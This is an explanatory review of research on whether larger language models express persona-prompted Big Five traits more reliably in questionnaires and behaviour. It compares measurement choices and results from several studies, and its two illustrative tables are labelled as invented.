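# Model size and induced personality: do larger language models act more reliably on the traits they are given?

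## What it means for a model to act on a trait it was given

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Users often want a model to play a particular character, such as a patient tutor or a nervous customer for a trainee salesperson to practise on, and they mostly do this by describing the character in words. An induced trait is one that a model shows because someone set it. When someone asks the model what it is like, it usually answers in keeping with the trait. This does not establish whether it also makes the decisions that a patient or nervous character would make, or whether larger models do so more reliably than small ones.

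### Size and training

"Larger" here means having more parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The "70B" in Llama 2 70B means that the model has 70 billion of them. Developers often release several sizes together as a model family, with broadly similar training; Llama 2 came in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only some of its parts, so comparisons usually use its active parameters, those in use for a given token. Mixtral 8x7B has 12.9 billion active parameters.

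A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions with suitable responses, and often on people's preferences between responses. This matters a good deal for induced traits because a request to play a character is an instruction, and a base model may just continue the character description with more description. The training regime is everything about training apart from size (the data and how much of it, the instruction tuning, the learning from preferences). Large models often differ from small ones in training regime as well as size.

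### Giving a model a trait and asking about it

Most of the research describes personality by the Big Five: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, diligence), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Psychologists measure these traits in people with questionnaires. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological testing on language models, describes the two questionnaires that recur most. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements, which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score for each trait is the average rating of its statements. The IPIP-NEO covers the same traits with 300 statements.

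A model's answers to such a questionnaire are its self-report. The term carries no claim that the model looks inward. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, did not even let their models write an answer. They presented each statement on its own, compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible ratings as the next piece of text, and took the likeliest. (A peer-reviewed version of the work, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.)

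The usual way to induce a trait is a persona prompt, a piece of text that tells the model what character to adopt. Researchers can also alter the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, but the prompt is the ordinary case. Serapio-García and colleagues built theirs from 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Adding "a bit", "very" or "extremely" gave them nine levels. Level 1 of extraversion is extremely silent (and extremely timid, and so on), level 4 a bit silent, level 5 neither silent nor talkative, level 9 extremely talkative. A short prompt at level 9, in the pattern they used, would run:

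> For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: "I like to remodel homes. I'm extremely talkative, extremely energetic and extremely bold."

The remark about remodelling is unrelated to extraversion. The researchers combined each level with 50 such biographical details, so they got a spread of scores at each level rather than a single score that might depend on one wording.

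### From the prompt to a choice

A persona prompt can affect how a model rates itself on a questionnaire, the style of the text it writes, and the choices it makes in a task. Each of these effects is harder to produce than the one before. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) contains the statement "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and a model whose prompt includes the words "extremely talkative" can rate that statement correctly by matching the word "talkative". To write a talkative message, the model has to display the trait itself.

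A task that asks the model to make a choice may not name the trait at all. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) adapted the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards raise the score and bad cards lower it. A model prompted to have strong self-control has to infer that such a character would turn over fewer cards, and then do so. In their sycophancy test, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers check whether it changes its answer. One would expect an agreeable character to change its answer more often, but the dilemma does not mention agreeableness.

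Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, matched trait and task more closely. They wrote short scenarios, each targeting one facet of a Big Five trait, in which the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99 (such as points to hand out or a price to pay) and then explains the reasoning behind it. They kept only scenarios in which people's scored responses correlated with their questionnaire scores. This makes a model's failure to show a trait easier to interpret, because a task that gives no opportunity to express the trait will show no effect of it, whatever the model does.

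A persona prompt can affect a model's behaviour directly, without acting through its questionnaire answers, because the prompt is still in the model's input when the task begins. If the model has answered a questionnaire earlier in the same conversation, those answers are also part of its input, and it may simply stay consistent with them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of priming from common-cause coupling, where something stable in the model shapes both the answers and the behaviour. Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes the priming.

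One also has to know how the model behaves by default, with no persona. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dialogues written without a specified personality as its baseline for this reason. If a model already gives way to the user in nine dilemmas out of ten, an agreeable persona can add very little, and the difference between "agreeable" and "no persona" will be close to zero even if the model follows persona prompts well. Comparing the lowest and highest prompted levels of the trait avoids most of this problem.

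### What to measure

Trait control is how far and how regularly the self-report moves when the prompted level changes. "How far" and "how regularly" need different numbers. For regularity, Serapio-García and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each prompted level and each score by its rank and correlates the ranks:

ρ = covariance of the two sets of ranks ÷ (standard deviation of the level ranks × standard deviation of the score ranks)

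It equals 1 if scores always rise with the level, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if they always fall. Ranks are the right choice because nobody knows whether the step from "very" to "extremely" is as big as the step from "a bit" to the plain adjective. But ranks discard distance. A model whose score crept from 2.9 to 3.1 in nine orderly steps would get a perfect ρ. So the same researchers also report the gap between the extremes:

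Δ = median score at level 9 − median score at level 1

Scores run from 1 to 5, so Δ can be at most 4. Yang and colleagues instead measure how far scores are from a target, which they set at 4 for a high persona and 2 for a low one. A smaller distance is better, but a model that scored 3 whatever the prompt would miss both targets by one point, so a distance of one point can mean the prompt had no effect.

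The behavioural effect is how far the model's choices move when the prompted level changes. If there are several levels, the natural measure is a slope:

b = covariance of level and behaviour ÷ variance of level

The coefficient b is the average change in behaviour for one step up in the prompt, measured in the task's units, such as cards turned over. It treats the steps as equal, whereas ρ does not. If there are only a persona and a no-persona condition, the difference between their averages can be used instead. Some published coefficients look like b but measure something else. Han and colleagues, for example, reversed the regression and used the model's behaviour to predict whether a persona had been in the prompt. A coefficient near zero in their regression means that behaviour is a poor predictor of whether a persona was present, and does not show how many more or fewer cards the model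 turned over because of the persona.

Trait–behaviour coupling is how well the self-reported trait level predicts what the model does. This one can go wrong while both of the others look healthy, for instance if the prompt moves answers and choices alike but the runs with the highest scores are not the runs with the most trait-like choices. Kocielnik and colleagues measure coupling as an ordinary correlation within a single model, over about 54 runs with different settings. Han and colleagues use a coarser measure. For each pairing of a trait with a task they take the direction that research on people would lead one to expect, and count how often the model's association points that way:

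share = associations with the expected sign ÷ all associations

By chance alone, the share would average 50 per cent. It ignores strength, so a very weak association counts as much as a strong one. It is also noisy when there are few associations. With twenty independent associations whose signs were decided by coin toss, the share would fall outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent about one time in four.

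If people are the standard, we should expect only a weak link between a model's traits and its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues cite human research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, or some 4 per cent of the variation. Big Five traits are meant to describe a person across situations, and many other things affect behaviour in any one situation. Questions about the intention to do one specific thing predict better, at about 0.47. A low correlation between agreeableness and one sycophancy test is therefore weak evidence of a problem with a model. However, the human figures come from differences between people who mostly sit in the middle of the scale, whereas persona prompts can ask for both ends of it. A wider spread in the trait should make a real association easier to see, so a low correlation under extreme personas is stronger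 evidence of a problem.

Yang and colleagues also measure what they call the knowledge–decision gap. They put self-report and behaviour on the same 1-to-5 scale, square the difference for each Big Five trait, and average over the traits and over repeated runs. The gap measures only how well the two agree, so a model that scores 3 on every questionnaire and in every task has a gap of zero even though it has no discernible personality. The researchers suspected this pattern in the smallest model they tested.

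### An invented comparison

The following numbers are invented. Two models receive prompts for agreeableness at level 1 and at level 9. They fill in a questionnaire, then play a game. The behaviour of interest is the fraction of rounds in which each model cooperates.

| Invented data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, level 1 to level 9 | 2.2 to 3.7 | 1.2 to 4.7 |
| Change in self-report (Δ) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
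| Cooperation, level 1 to level 9 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Change in cooperation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Change in cooperation per prompted level | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Change in cooperation per point of self-report | 0.067 | 0.057 |

The large model's trait control is more than twice as good as the small model's, and its behavioural effect is exactly twice as large, so a developer who wants a more cooperative agent should choose it. But its self-report shifted by proportionally more than its behaviour did, so each point of self-report goes with less behaviour, 0.057 against 0.067 in the small model. Someone who used the small model's ratio to predict the large model's behaviour would expect its cooperation to shift by 0.23, which is more than it actually shifts.

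The last row of the table is not a correlation either. If cooperation rose in perfect step with self-report in both models, they would tie with a correlation of 1. The averages also don't show whether the large model reaches 0.70 every time or varies between 0.4 and 1.0 from run to run, and many people would mean that kind of consistency by "reliable". The claim that larger models are more reliable is therefore incomplete without a stated measure.

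### Why size might help, or not

One reason to expect larger models to do better is that a persona prompt is both a text to understand and an instruction to follow, and larger models tend to be better at both. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms that help a model follow instructions and understand language also let it emulate a personality. They add that a larger network has more capacity to attend to several parts of a description at once, which should matter most when the prompt sets all five traits together. If this is right, trait control should improve with size. The behavioural effect should grow too, because working out what a timid character would do with 32 cards also requires understanding.

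Larger models might instead act less reliably on a trait given in a prompt. Instruction tuning gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, and a larger model may hold to that character more firmly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models took on other personas more readily after researchers shifted their internal activations slightly away from the assistant. The default therefore seems to resist other personas, but this finding doesn't show that it resists more in larger models. How strongly it resists may depend more on training than on size. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined two models and concluded that their defaults track training.

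The two expectations can both be right, about different outcomes. A large model might follow the description closely on a questionnaire, where its answers have little consequence, but fall back on its default in a task where the persona calls for being rude or reckless. The prompt would then change its self-reports a lot but its behaviour very little. If firm defaults are the cause, prompts for traits that the assistant character lacks would fall well short of their target in behaviour, while prompts for traits that it already has would appear to succeed without having changed anything. Poor understanding should instead weaken the effect of both high and low prompts.

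## Questionnaire experiments: how far prompted trait scores move in small and large models

Much of the evidence on trait control and size comes from a study by Serapio-García and colleagues. They gave personality tests to 18 models from five families: Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 2, Mistral AI's Mistral and Mixtral, and OpenAI's GPT. In shaping experiments on the 12 instruction-tuned models, they varied the trait levels in the persona prompt and recorded how far the questionnaire scores moved with them. They excluded the six base models because their answers were too inconsistent to give meaningful results. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and are several generations old. The figures below come from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, also covers 18 models and also finds stronger evidence of reliable and valid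 scores in the larger, instruction-tuned ones.

### One trait at a time

The researchers began with a list of adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five traits. They matched each adjective to a facet, one of the 30 narrower traits that the IPIP-NEO questionnaire measures. Where a facet had too few adjectives, a specialist in psychological measurement wrote more, which brought the total to 104. For example, the adjectives for orderliness, a facet of conscientiousness, are "messy" and "orderly".

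Five traits at nine levels make 45 descriptions, which combine with the 50 biographical details to give 2,250 prompts. Each model rated all 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO for each prompt, giving 675,000 ratings per model. The models saw each statement separately, so they could not look back at earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

Scores nearly always rose with the prompted level. In eleven of the twelve models, the rank correlation ρ averaged at least 0.80 over the five traits. The exception was Llama 2-Chat 7B, which averaged about 0.75, with only 0.56 for openness. Above that size, the number of parameters hardly matters on this measure. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, averaged 0.94 at 8 billion parameters and 0.96 at 540 billion.

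The gap Δ distinguishes between the models much better. The table shows its average across the five traits (maximum 4), first for prompts that set one trait and then for the harder experiment that set all five together. Several of these averages are calculated from the study's figures for each trait.

| Model | Active parameters | Δ, one trait set | Δ, all five set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.21 |
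| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 12.9 billion | 2.56 | 1.34 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 7 billion | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 13 billion | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 70 billion | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 62 billion | 3.15 | 2.18 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 2.46 | 0.98 |
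| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed, fewer than GPT-4o | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Mistral 7B Instruct is an example of a model whose scores are orderly but barely move. Its ρ was about 0.80, yet its median agreeableness rose only from 2.33 under the most disagreeable persona to 3.27 under the most agreeable one. Some of the questionnaire's statements describe the trait and others describe its opposite, so a model that gives every statement the same rating scores near 3. The 3.27 therefore shouldn't be read as a mildly agreeable character, and a small Δ can mean that the model got many of the statements wrong.

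Within each family, the larger model's scores moved further, and every model known to have 62 billion parameters or more had an average gap of at least 3. Across families, the gap follows size less consistently. The three smallest models have almost the same number of parameters, but their gaps are 0.78, 1.55 and 2.01. The difference between Mistral 7B Instruct and Flan-PaLM 8B (1.23 points) is larger than the difference between Flan-PaLM 8B and Flan-PaLM 62B (1.01 points). Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, trained on more data for its size, nearly matched Flan-PaLM 540B on agreeableness, with a gap of 3.38 against 3.46.

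These scores also help to show whether weak trait control comes from a firm default character or from poor understanding. If a firm default were the cause, models should fall short mainly when prompted for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness or high neuroticism, and larger models should fall short by more if their defaults are firmer. Flan-PaLM 8B did fall short by more in those three cases, with median scores an average of 1.24 points from the end of the scale, against 0.74 at the flattering ends of the same traits. But for Flan-PaLM 540B the averages were 0.19 at the unflattering ends and 0.15 at the flattering ends, and GPT-4o scored 1.07 for agreeableness when prompted to be extremely disagreeable. Llama 2-Chat 7B fell short by more at the flattering ends (1.51, against 1.09 at the unflattering ends). The larger models' scores thus came close to the unflattering extremes when the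 prompt called for them, and the small models' weak scores look more like poor understanding.

A prompt that targets one trait should also leave the others unchanged. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the median openness score stayed near 3.00 while the researchers varied the other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores shifted more when prompts targeted other traits, but always less than when prompts targeted them directly.

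### All five traits at once

Most characters that people want a model to play have more than one trait. In the second experiment, the researchers set all five traits together, each at either level 1 or level 9. The 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each paired with 50 biographical details, gave 1,600 prompts per model. For any one trait, half of the prompts set the low extreme and half the high, and the other four traits are balanced across the two halves. The gap between the median scores of the two halves shows how well a model picks out the description of that trait from a long list of adjectives about the other traits.

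Every model did worse when the prompt set several traits at once than when it set only one. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 under low prompts to 4.12 under high prompts when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set several. For Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2-Chat 7B, setting several traits meant that scores under low and high prompts no longer formed clearly separate groups.

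Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that larger networks can attend to more parts of a description at once. (The larger PaLM models have more layers and more attention heads, the units that relate one part of a text to another.) If so, size should help more when the prompt sets five traits, the harder experiment, than when it sets one. The results match this prediction only from 8 to 62 billion parameters, where Flan-PaLM's five-trait gap nearly quadruples and its single-trait gap grows by half. From 62 to 540 billion, the five-trait gap grows from 2.38 to 2.53, a smaller gain than in the single-trait gap.

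Llama 2-Chat fits the explanation poorly at any size. All three versions lost between 54 and 58 per cent of their single-trait movement when the prompt set five traits, so the 70B model kept no larger a share than the 7B model. Llama 2-Chat 70B and Flan-PaLM 62B are about the same size and had nearly the same gap when the prompt set a single trait, but with five traits Flan-PaLM's gap was 2.38 and Llama's was 1.33. Something other than parameter count must explain that difference. Flan-PaLM was tuned on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, while Llama 2-Chat was also tuned for people's preferences and for safety. The models differ in other ways too, though, so the cause can't be identified from this experiment.

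Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median score of 3.79 on neuroticism even when the prompt called for extreme calm, and 2.75 on conscientiousness even when it called for extreme diligence. In such prompts, half of the other traits, on average, are set to their low extreme, with adjectives like "immoral" and "unfriendly". These adjectives may affect the model's answers about the other traits, so that it describes a generally unpleasant character instead of the specific mix it was given.

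Extraversion is the clearest exception to the size trend. With all five traits set, both 62B models had larger gaps on it than Flan-PaLM 540B (3.44 and 3.40 against 2.91), and GPT-4o mini had a slightly larger gap than GPT-4o (3.42 against 3.34). Extraversion also moved the most of any trait in all ten PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT models. The researchers suggest that even smaller models learn it well because people write about it so much and in so many ways. This would explain why small models match larger ones on extraversion, but not why the largest model does worse. On openness, Llama 2-Chat 13B also had a larger gap than the 70B version (1.10 against 0.87).

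### Choosing what to do in a scenario

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called TRAIT in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* Its questions are about what to do in a situation, whereas IPIP-NEO statements have the model describe itself. They started from the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory and 27 from a questionnaire on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). With GPT-4's help, they expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. They then wrote five scenarios for each description, based on everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge, for a total of 8,000 questions.

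In one question, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. The model chooses among four options, two that would suit an extravert, such as keeping the walks social, and two that would suit an introvert. Two psychologists who judged which options were which in a sample of 200 were right 97.5 per cent of the time. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it prefers an option that reflects a high level of the trait, so choosing at random would give about 50.

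Lee and colleagues found that the scenarios drew fewer refusals. Models free to write their own answers refused about half of the statements on the ordinary self-description questionnaires, but only about 3 per cent of TRAIT's questions. The 18-model study could not detect refusals, because its scoring compared only the probabilities of the permitted ratings. Its figures show which rating a model would be most likely to give if it gave one.

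Lee and colleagues then prompted four models to be high or low on each of the eight traits and counted how often their choices matched the persona. GPT-4 matched it 95.2 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 88.3 per cent, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 83.8 per cent and Llama 2-Chat 7B 73.3 per cent. These results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not disclosed how large its two models are, and the Mistral and Llama models are the same size but scored about ten points apart.

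The differences between traits are more informative. Prompts for a high level of a trait succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time on average, but prompts for high neuroticism succeeded only 72.3 per cent of the time and prompts for high psychopathy 79.8 per cent. Low conscientiousness was also hard to produce. Lee and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning, the part of training that makes a model helpful and harmless, is the cause, at least for psychopathy. This looks like the effect of a firm default, which the largest models' self-descriptions did not show. But prompts for the other two dark traits, high Machiavellianism and high narcissism, succeeded 87.3 and 85.4 per cent of the time, though one would expect alignment tuning to make them just as hard to produce. The averages also mix two strong models with two small ones, so some of the shortfall may arise because small models do badly on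 any difficult trait.

### Newer open models, and better prompts

*Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) used TRAIT's Big Five questions to compare sizes within two newer families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. It made the scoring stricter by asking each question in two wordings and giving credit only if the model picked a high-trait option both times, so a model choosing at random would score about 25 per cent. It prompted only for high levels of each trait, so its results show movement upwards from the default and have no equivalent of Δ.

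The table compares results from three conditions, averaged here over the five traits. The first has no persona. In the second, the prompt tells the model to be an assistant with the trait and adds a description taken from the Big Five Inventory. The third uses a profile tailored to the model. To make one, a language model repeatedly rewrote a character description, guided by the versions that had scored best on 200 practice questions. The researchers then tested the best version on the 800 other questions for that trait.

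| Model | No persona | Trait description | Tailored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 57% | 46% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45% | 70% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 79% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 63% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 70% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 41% | 55% | 65% |

With the plain description, the score rises with size in both families, and the largest jump by far is from 1 billion parameters to 3 or 4 billion. The two smallest models gained almost nothing from any prompt, and Gemma 3 1B moved in the wrong direction. Above that size, the advantage of a larger model depends much on the quality of the prompt. A tailored profile took Gemma 3 4B to 84 per cent, slightly above the 12B model with either kind of prompt. Dai and colleagues conclude that tailoring is most useful for mid-sized models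 and that a simple description is enough for large ones. However, the search that produced the profiles selected for success on TRAIT questions, so the profiles may work less well on other measures.

The Mistral model in the last row has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.2 3B but scored lower with both kinds of persona, so parameter count is again a poor guide to scores across model families.

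Prompt wording mattered most for neuroticism. Dai and colleagues also tried an existing set of prompts that describe each trait as a short portrait of a person. The portrait raised Gemma 3 27B's neuroticism score from 32 to only 41 per cent, while the plain description raised it to 92 and the profile optimised on Llama 3.1 8B raised it to 99. If they had used only the portrait, they might well have concluded that the model's training prevented it from expressing neuroticism. TRAIT's finding that neuroticism resists prompting therefore calls for caution, because its prompts may explain part of the resistance.

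They also tested whether Gemma 3 27B could express a trait by degrees, using "an assistant with a bit" of the trait, the trait with no qualifier, and "very". Extraversion rose from 18 per cent with no persona to 72, 78 and 90 per cent, so most of the increase came with "a bit". Neuroticism and agreeableness also rose in order, though the last step for agreeableness was only a tenth of a percentage point. Openness and conscientiousness did not rise in order. This is less fine control than the nine orderly steps that large models achieved on the IPIP-NEO, partly because the test records only which side a choice falls on. It cannot distinguish a very extraverted person from a mildly extraverted one, who might also choose the sociable option in most situations.

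### Why the smallest Gemma failed

Gemma 3 1B may fail because it does not know what extraversion or openness looks like in a situation, or because it knows but cannot follow the prompt. Dai and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations with a much simpler instruction, which included no character or description and only told the model to choose the option that shows the trait. Scores fell on every trait compared with no instruction, for instance from 61 to 42 per cent on openness and from 45 to 25 per cent on extraversion. The researchers take this to rule out poor instruction-following as the cause, and conclude that the model lacks an understanding of personality.

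The test doesn't support so firm a conclusion. It does count against some explanations, such as the length of the persona description or a specific difficulty with role play. But "choose the option that shows extraversion" is still an instruction, and a model that cannot follow instructions about multiple-choice questions would fail it whether or not it understood extraversion. Separating these two explanations would require an instruction of the same form but unrelated to personality, such as "choose the option that mentions food". If the model could follow that instruction but still failed with extraversion, a lack of understanding would be the better explanation.

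Given the size of the drop, a third possibility is that the added sentence disrupted the model's answers, so that it chose differently when the question was reworded. Such inconsistency would lower the score under the stricter scoring even if the model had no tendency to choose against the trait. Under the simple instruction, the scores for extraversion and neuroticism were 25 and 26 per cent, about what independent random choices would give.

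The same ambiguity affects the comparison across sizes. Larger models understand trait words better and follow instructions better, and answering a questionnaire in persona requires both abilities. These experiments give good reason to expect a larger model of the same family to score higher, up to a point, but they don't show which ability causes the improvement.

### Picking the matching answer

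A model can also score high without behaving any differently, because it can match words in the statement to words in its prompt. This could easily have happened in the 18-model study, since the researchers had matched the adjectives in the prompts to the facets that the questionnaire measures. Probability scoring makes such matching especially easy, because the model doesn't have to write anything in character.

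TRAIT's scenarios make word-matching harder, since the question about the walk never mentions extraversion. But the model is still given the options and only has to recognise which one an extravert would choose. Dai and colleagues gave Gemma 3 1B a simple instruction that a more capable model could follow to get a high score on TRAIT without playing any character. A persona prompt may work in the same way, as an indirect request to pick the matching option. Larger models should also be better at recognising that option, so scores would rise with size even if the persona had no effect on what the model did outside the test.

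Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personality Without Persons?* that psychologists developed and validated these inventories for humans, and that it is unclear whether they apply to language models. Decades of research have connected people's agreeableness scores to their conduct, but a model's score is informative about its behaviour only if someone establishes the same connection for models. Stephen Fitz and Peter Romero, two members of the 18-model team, wrote in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) that little was still known about how changing a model's traits affects its behaviour. The team's earlier study had begun to examine this by having the largest model in each family write social media posts in character.

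## Repeated-testing studies: whether trait scores are steadier in larger models

A questionnaire score is a poor basis for predicting behaviour if it changes with the order of the questions, say, from 4.2 to 3.1 on agreeableness. The 18-model study presented every statement on its own, so question order could not affect its results. Other researchers tested how steady the scores are by giving models the same questionnaire many times while changing something that should not affect the score.

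### How noise weakens a correlation

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If the noise in the trait score is unrelated to the noise in the behaviour measure, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait score × reliability of behaviour measure)

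In the following invented example, the true correlation between trait and behaviour is 0.6 in both models, and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.8. The models differ only in how noisy their questionnaire scores are. The true trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for "similar personas" and 1.5 for "extreme personas".

| Invented data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in trait score (standard deviation) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
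| Reliability, similar personas | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Observed correlation, similar personas | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Reliability, extreme personas | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Observed correlation, extreme personas | 0.51 | 0.53 |

When personas are similar, the large model appears to act more consistently on its traits, although the true trait–behaviour coupling is the same in both models. The difference almost disappears with extreme personas, because the noise is small compared with the spread of the true scores. A difference in coupling between model sizes may therefore come from the questionnaire alone, especially if the personas are similar.

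### Repeating and reordering

Rerunning an identical prompt usually changes scores little. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models answered a clinical questionnaire in the role of a patient, 50 times for each version of the prompt. For five of the six, the standard deviation averaged only 2 to 4 per cent of the mean score. *PTCBENCH* (2026) also reports minimal variation in models' default trait scores over five trials.

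Reordering the questions is a harder test. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) used it in their PERSIST framework, described in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, ranging from 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models rated 71 statements from the Big Five Inventory and a dark-triad questionnaire.

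In the basic experiment, a model rated the 71 statements one at a time in a single conversation, so its earlier answers stayed in its input. The researchers repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text, to zero, so almost all the variation came from the order. For each statement, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's ratings across the runs. In further experiments, they reworded the statements in 100 ways, removed the conversation history, changed the persona, or had the model reason before answering.

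### The gain from size

With a helpful-assistant persona, larger models gave steadier answers, and the trend was statistically clear. But even above 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 on the 5-point scale. If a model rates a statement 5 in nine runs and 4 in a tenth, the standard deviation is 0.3. The study includes only three models of this size: Llama 3.1 405B and two DeepSeek models, which have 671 billion parameters according to the study's model list.

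The remaining noise of 0.3 is for single statements, whereas a Big Five score averages about nine of them. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the noise to about 0.1, and the reliability for the similar personas in the invented example would be 0.96. If reordering pushed all nine answers in the same direction, the noise would stay at 0.3 and the reliability would be 0.74. Even then, an observed correlation between trait scores and behaviour would keep 86 per cent of its strength, before accounting for any noise in the behaviour measure. Noise of this size is a nuisance for someone who relies on a single answer, but it would not hide a strong link between trait scores and behaviour.

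Larger models' scores may be steadier partly because they lie nearer the ends of the scale. The larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, often beyond the usual human range. A model whose average rating is close to 5 has little room to vary. For an average of m on a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation cannot exceed √((5 − m)(m − 1)), which is 2.0 for an average of 3 but only 0.87 for an average of 4.8. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling may explain some of the reduction. If it does, a large model might be less steady when a persona calls for a moderate level of a trait.

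The researchers also measured perplexity, which reflects a model's uncertainty about its answer and equals 1 when the model is certain. Perplexity did not fall as model size increased. The larger models' answers depended less on question order, but there is no sign that the models were more certain of each answer.

### Earlier answers, new wordings and reasoning

Question order can affect the answers only because earlier answers remain in the conversation. At temperature zero, a model that sees each statement in a fresh conversation should give the same answers in any order. Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of this history separately by comparing reworded questionnaires with and without it. History made the answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger models.

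A large model may thus be using its earlier answers to keep its later ones consistent, while a small model's earlier answers more easily make its later ones inconsistent. Consistency is useful in a long conversation, but if it comes only from the earlier answers, it would not carry over to a new conversation.

The four larger models appear to be Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B, the last of which has only 22 billion active parameters. The very low p-values do not make up for the small number of models. In the 2025 preprint, for example, the test of rewording in the large models counted 284 questions, 71 from each model. This test can show that the effect holds across the questions in these models, but four models are a small basis for generalising to others of their size.

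Rewording the statements caused more variation than reordering them in the four large models, while the smaller models showed no significant difference. This suggests that size reduces the variation from wording less than the variation from order. It does not show that large models are more sensitive to wording than small ones, because the researchers compared each model with its own results under reordering, which were already steadier in large models.

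Reasoning made the answers less steady. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, variation rose with the amount of reasoning, and Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models also varied more with reasoning than without it. Perplexity mostly fell, so the models were more confident in individual answers even though those answers agreed less from run to run. The researchers' explanation is that a model produces different justifications on different runs, which lead to different conclusions. The size of the effect may depend on the temperature, which was 0.6 both with and without reasoning, because a longer text involves more random choices that can change the answer.

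Answers varied about as much when the questionnaires were adapted for language models, which suggests that the original wording was not the main cause of the variation. A statement about being "depressed, blue" has no obvious meaning for a language model, so Tosato and colleagues changed it to "Focuses on negative aspects". They conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their results do not establish this, because they measured only self-reports and did not isolate the effect of any feature of the architecture.

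### Steadiness under a persona

The assistant persona is close to a model's default behaviour, so the gain from size under that persona may not extend to induced traits. Some of the same researchers had studied this question earlier in two workshop papers. *LLMs and Personalities*, by Tosato, Hegazy and colleagues (2024), reported that larger models were more consistent under most personas, though the pattern varied a good deal by trait and persona.

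In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families with 100 question orders. Under the assistant persona, the variance of the trait scores fell as model size rose. Under a depression persona, the variance of neuroticism was lowest at intermediate sizes. Under a schizophrenia persona, variance spiked sharply at around 32 billion parameters, again mainly in neuroticism. Larger models were therefore not always steadier under these two personas.

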